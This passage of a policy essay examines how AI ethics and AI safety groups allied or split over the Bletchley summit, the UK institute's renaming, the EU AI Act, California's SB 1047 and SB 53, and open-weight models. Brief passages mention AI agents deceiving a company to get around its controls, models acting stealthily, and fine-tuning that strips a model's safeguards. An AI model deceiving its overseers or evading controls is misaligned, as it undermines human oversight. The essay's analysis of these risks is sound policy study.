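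Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial motives and ideas about existential risk, but their counts can't separate the two. Alignment also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, so a company might favour it without fearing extinction. Only 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, after adjusting for each institution's share of the authors. Companies may also have relabelled some work on bias, since Strauss and colleagues observe that they increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality. Papers are also an imperfect guide to staffing, because companies don't publish all their research.

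### The missing comparison

A rise in funding for both sides doesn't refute the distraction argument, which concerns what present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Budgets don't record that. Searches for copyright, for example, may have risen less than they otherwise would have. A fall in ethics funding wouldn't prove the argument either, since it might have another cause, such as a foundation's losses on the stock market.

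A better test would compare institutions that the talk of extinction reached with similar ones that it did not. Suppose one group of foundations began to discuss existential risk in 2023 and another group never did, and each had been spending $10 million a year on present harms. By 2026 the first group spends $15 million and the second $18 million. Both have increased their spending, but the first has increased it by $3 million less:

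(15 − 10) − (18 − 10) = −3.

That $3 million would be the estimated cost of distraction if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Researchers could check this assumption by comparing the groups' growth rates before 2023. It would be hard to satisfy, because foundations that take up existential risk probably differ from the rest in other ways.

Researchers could run a quicker version of the same test on newspaper coverage. The Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction on a single day, 30 May 2023, so they could count stories about wrongful arrests or biased lending in the following weeks and compare the total with the number that earlier trends predicted. If the statement displaced those stories, newspapers that gave it a lot of space should show a larger drop than those that barely mentioned it. Foundations could also let researchers see their files on rejected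 applications, which would show whether a project on present harms lost funding to one on catastrophe or to something unrelated to AI.

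## Laws, institutes and campaigns where the two sides allied or split

Positions on particular laws and institutions are better evidence than budgets of whether AI ethics and AI safety have incompatible goals. Since 2023, some groups concerned with present harms have opposed measures on catastrophic risk, some have supported them for their own reasons, and some have taken no position.

### The Bletchley summit

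On 30 October 2023, two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The signatories included the AI Now Institute, Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations with tens of millions of members. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces the letter. They objected to a closed event about the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of harm were an algorithm that fires someone, a lender that judges people by postcode, and discredited predictive policing. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation that signed the letter, separately criticised the guest list.

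They wanted the people most exposed to AI to have an equal seat, but did not ask Sunak to drop catastrophic risk. They argued that dealing with present problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

Governments acknowledged the concerns of AI ethics but did little else about them. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union called fairness, accountability, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important", but their plans for further work, including a research network, were about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. The AI Fringe, a separate programme of events held alongside the summit, had a wider range of speakers, but its participants did not negotiate the declaration.

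At least one researcher on the safety side took much the same view of bias as the critics. In a *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the researcher welcomed the references to human rights and bias, and pointed out that these problems arise in many systems already in use, often affecting vulnerable people. The split at Bletchley was therefore over who attended and what they discussed, and discrimination could get less time without anyone there claiming it was unimportant.

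### The institute that dropped bias

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. Sunak said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

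Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut out bias, and that it was unclear who would now deal with it. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. That may be true of his staff's work, but Sunak had described a different remit.

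The safety community lost much less. Anthropic signed a partnership with the government that day, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would keep working with the institute. That July the institute launched a fund for alignment research.

This case comes closest to what the distraction argument predicts, because an official body dropped a present harm and kept working on catastrophic risk. But the government cited crime, national security and economic growth as its reasons, and its examples of serious risks included fraud and images of child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. Criminals commit those, whereas bias usually comes from the ordinary decisions of employers, lenders and governments. Birtwistle mentioned scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. A security agency is unlikely to investigate its own government's welfare software.

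In the United States both communities lost ground at first. At a summit in Paris that same week, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "strangle" AI, and neither the US nor the UK signed the summit's declaration. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language resembled the new American position. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with the American safety institute. In June the administration also dropped "safety" from the institute's name.

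Tests for dangerous capabilities later returned as a national security measure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an executive order directed security officials to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. It also directed them to ask developers for access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before the models' first release to trusted partners. Companies take part voluntarily. Because the benchmark measures cyber abilities, it will not detect problems such as bias in a hiring program.

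### A European law for both kinds of harm

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses both communities' concerns in one law. It bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for systems used in sensitive decisions such as hiring and lending. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

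The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, barely covered general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute lobbied to include them. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief with the same demand, signed by Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna among others. Two weeks earlier, Gebru and her colleagues had dismissed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter as hype. The brief's signatories argued that harm can start during development, and that a company should not be able to pass all responsibility to its customers with a legal disclaimer. The Future of Life Institute was more worried about what powerful models might become capable of. Both reasons supported the same amendment, and legislators adopted rules of this kind.

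Human rights groups wanted a complete ban on live face recognition in public places, but legislators left exceptions for the police. The groups lost to governments that wanted the technology, and the chapter on powerful models had little to do with the outcome.

### California's two bills

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the version of that June would have required developers to:

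- write a safety protocol before training, and be able to shut down every copy they controlled
- assess the risks before release and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

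Under SB 1047's definition, a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not have caused "critical harm", but the bill's three sponsors did not all come from AI safety. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Another, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality. The third, Encode Justice, is a youth organisation that began in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions. Labour organisations also supported the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Nathan Calvin of the Center's lobbying arm told KQED that people could support the bill without finding killer-machine stories plausible. No leading AI ethics research group appears in the Assembly committee's summary of sponsors, supporters and opponents.

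Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations opposed the bill. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that they objected that it regulated how companies develop models rather than the harms people cause by using them. A group of academic AI researchers called the bill's public benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" in a statement published by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce.

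Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He said a law covering only the largest models could give people a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or made critical decisions, as Digitpatrox's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill* reports. Many people in AI ethics would use the same criteria to choose which systems to regulate. But the veto did nothing for people facing such decisions, and Newsom also mentioned the burden on companies and California's lead in the industry. An argument about present harms can therefore help defeat a law on catastrophe, the reverse of what the distraction argument describes.

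Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a much weaker bill, SB 53, on their report. The Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Wiener answered objections by dropping independent audits and protection for whistleblowers who work as contractors, and by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, the fine for a first offence could have been 10% of the cost of developing the model, which would have come to at least $10 million.

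A broad alliance supported California's SB 53, but the safety advocates' allies were mostly union, privacy and child-safety campaigners, not the researchers who had argued with them in 2023. Among the bill's supporters, the committee's register lists the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory alongside the state's labour federation, the Service Employees International Union, Oakland Privacy, the children's group Common Sense Media, and Anthropic. The head of the Omidyar Network, one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, praised the bill in a release on the California Senate website. The AI Now Institute, Gebru's DAIR Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League appear on neither side of the register, though that may only mean they spent their time elsewhere.

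Those allies got little for their own causes. The law includes plans for a public computing cluster to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", if legislators fund it. Labour groups get three of the 14 seats on the body that designs it, and ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups get another three.

Safety advocates also got less than they wanted. A developer must report the theft of a model or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

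New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027.

### The campaign to keep state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws, a form of federal pre-emption (national law overriding state law). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The Future of Life Institute had opposed the ban, and Amodei had argued against it in the *New York Times*.

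The AI Now Institute opposes later bills that it says amount to a moratorium on state laws about how people use AI. Its *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* lists Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, and Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits.

After Congress refused him a moratorium on state AI laws, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination by name, and it also put laws such as SB 53 at risk. The AI ethics and AI safety communities therefore each had a law to defend, and neither had to be persuaded that the other's mattered more. Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies in September 2026 provided no enforceable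 substitute for these laws.

| Case | AI ethics, labour and rights groups | AI safety groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Over 100 signatories objected to its agenda and guest list | CSER researcher welcomed the references to bias and rights | Further work on frontier AI; a new institute |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | AI Now wanted general-purpose models covered | Future of Life Institute wanted the same | A law on both kinds of harm |
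| SB 1047, 2024 | Unions in favour; no leading ethics research group prominent | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it | Vetoed |
| UK institute's new name, 2025 | Ada Lovelace Institute and Full Fact objected | No shared position; Anthropic kept working with it | Bias left the remit; alignment research continued |
| SB 53, 2025 | Unions and privacy groups in favour; AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League not on the register | Future of Life Institute and others in favour | A weaker law |
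| Federal pre-emption, from 2025 | AI Now opposed | Future of Life Institute opposed | Senate rejected a ban; Trump issued orders against state laws |

### Open weights and licences

The clearest conflict over remedies is about open models, also called open-weight models, whose developers publish their weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does. Some people who fear a catastrophe want to stop companies from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. Some also want to require companies to get a license before training or releasing such a model.

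Their main argument, which Casey Newton also made after the Hugging Face break-in, is that nobody can recall a model once it is public. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, which may have taken a company months to build, by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. The Assembly committee's staff reported estimates that GPT-4's training used about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), while OpenAI says that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000. If both figures are about right, someone could noticeably change a model with about one 65-millionth as much text as its original training used.

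Supporters of licences argue that lawsuits and fines come too late. The threat of paying compensation makes a carmaker careful, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. For similar reasons, governments already require approval before anyone sells a new drug or flies passengers in a new type of aircraft.

Opponents of both restrictions fear that a few companies will control a technology everyone depends on. Compliance costs are hardest for small firms to bear. A licence costing $5 million a year would take 1% of the income of a company that earns $500 million and half the income of one that earns $10 million. The companies that survived would decide what their models refuse to discuss, whom to serve and what to charge. They would also have a strong incentive to influence the licensing agency, and the government could demand favours from them by threatening to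 withdraw their licences. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will increasingly determine what information people see.

Open weights also let outsiders check and repair models. Karvonen and Marks could edit a model's internals to remove racial bias only when the model was open. Speakers of a neglected dialect can retrain an open model instead of waiting for a company to decide that serving them is profitable. In CalChamber's report, Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, argued that most of the discoveries behind modern AI came from open source and open science. CalChamber wanted whoever uses a model to do harm to be liable, because a developer cannot foresee every use.

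SB 1047 shows how hard it is to satisfy both sides. The Assembly committee promised that "the open source community can rest easy" because developers would have to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. That answered one objection, but the bill also barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a version someone else had lightly fine-tuned, could cause critical harm. A company that published weights would therefore have been responsible for changes made by strangers. The committee also denied that the bill created a licensing regime, but from 2028 developers would have needed a certificate from a state-approved auditor before releasing a covered model, which is very close to a licence for someone worried about concentrated power.

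Much of the dispute depends on how much a particular model adds to what criminals can already do. Both California bills excluded harm from information that was already publicly available. The arguments about power should prevail when a model only repeats what a search engine would find, because publishing it adds little danger, but not when it gives a competent biologist the missing steps to a pandemic virus. One person can therefore support publishing one model and oppose publishing another, but the question has to be reconsidered for each generation because the most capable models keep improving.

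Views on open AI models differ within both communities. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, Mozilla, which had just signed the civil-society letter, published a statement defending openness as a way to make AI safer. LeCun and Andrew Ng signed it. But David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and AI Now's Sarah Myers West argued in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that publishing a model does little to weaken large companies, which still own the computing power, the data and the routes to customers. Someone can therefore fear concentrated power and still doubt that open weights would reduce it. Many AI safety researchers, meanwhile, need open models to study how they work internally.

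Some rules avoid the conflict for ordinary models. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from certain paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans whether or not their weights are open, and gives no official the power to block a release. But if testing shows that a model could help someone cause mass deaths, a regulator has to choose between publication and restriction. Giving access only to approved researchers is a partial compromise, but someone would still have to choose them, and the critics' objection would apply to that person's power.

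### A shared association

The most ambitious joint institution is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian member organisation, the association grew out of the Bletchley summit after momentum towards international cooperation stalled. Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. It has more than 2,000 members, and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate.

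People who criticised the safety community in 2023 have taken part in the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Margaret Mitchell, who called the pause letter's neglect of active harms a privilege, sits on its community committee with her Hugging Face colleague Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, helps fund the association. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a grant of $1.85 million, and its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records another of $1.95 million. Both grants are for general support, but an association that relies heavily on one side's money may still find it awkward to criticise that side.

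The association's first conference, in Paris in February 2025, ended with a ten-point call to action. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), by a participant from a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, observed that the conference mostly drew people already committed to the cause. Within days, the American and British governments refused to sign the declaration of the larger summit in the same city. A second conference in 2026 drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

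IASEAI's main product so far is research, and no government has yet passed a law that it drafted. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference contain 58 items dated July 2026, including a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact, a study of bias in text and images, tests of whether models can act stealthily, and a draft treaty against building superintelligence too early. Few academic volumes would include all four. Judging by their titles, however, most of the papers belong to one field or the other, so the association has done more to bring the two communities together than to produce joint research.

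The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 was a looser attempt at cooperation. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who has spent years fighting disinformation. They warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and violations of human rights. Such a long list of concerns makes the call easy to sign, but governments would have to turn it into specific prohibitions, and by October 2026 they had not agreed on any.

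### Whether a common opponent explains the alliances

Olle Häggström called AI ethics and AI safety natural allies against the accelerationists. The accelerationists have organised, and The Standard reports that Anthropic now leads an effort to match the political spending of Marc Andreessen and his allies. Andreessen's side calls people worried about catastrophe a well-financed "cult" and a front for companies that want to use regulation to crush their rivals.

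A common opponent explains the campaign against pre-emption well, because Congress and then Trump threatened both communities' laws at once, but it explains other cases less well. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the trade associations all opposed SB 1047, yet the leading ethics research groups did not join the campaign for it. The two communities wanted the same change to the EU's AI Act in 2023, before accelerationists had much power in Washington, though they faced companies that preferred to leave responsibility with their customers. At Bletchley, the host government took risks from AI seriously but focused mostly on the risks that concerned one community.

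These cases suggest that the two communities cooperate when a single decision would hurt or help them both, whoever makes it, and drift apart when a government offers something to only one of them.

The populists who oppose the AI companies are already divided over what to do. TPR reports that in September 2026 the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon appeared at the same conference in Washington to demand restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator, and he proposed cutting China off from American AI technology, which would make Sanders' treaty very hard to negotiate.

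Accelerationists are still influential, so nobody can yet tell whether AI ethics and AI safety would keep cooperating if that influence faded. IASEAI is modest evidence that they might, since Russell's committee started work before Trump returned to office. A harder test would come if Congress offered strict national rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for ending all state AI laws. Many safety advocates might take that deal. Anthropic told California's legislators that frontier safety ideally belongs at the federal level, and SB 53's supporters accepted a clause that stops the state's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. But job applicants in Colorado would lose a law that protects them from algorithmic discrimination and get nothing in return.
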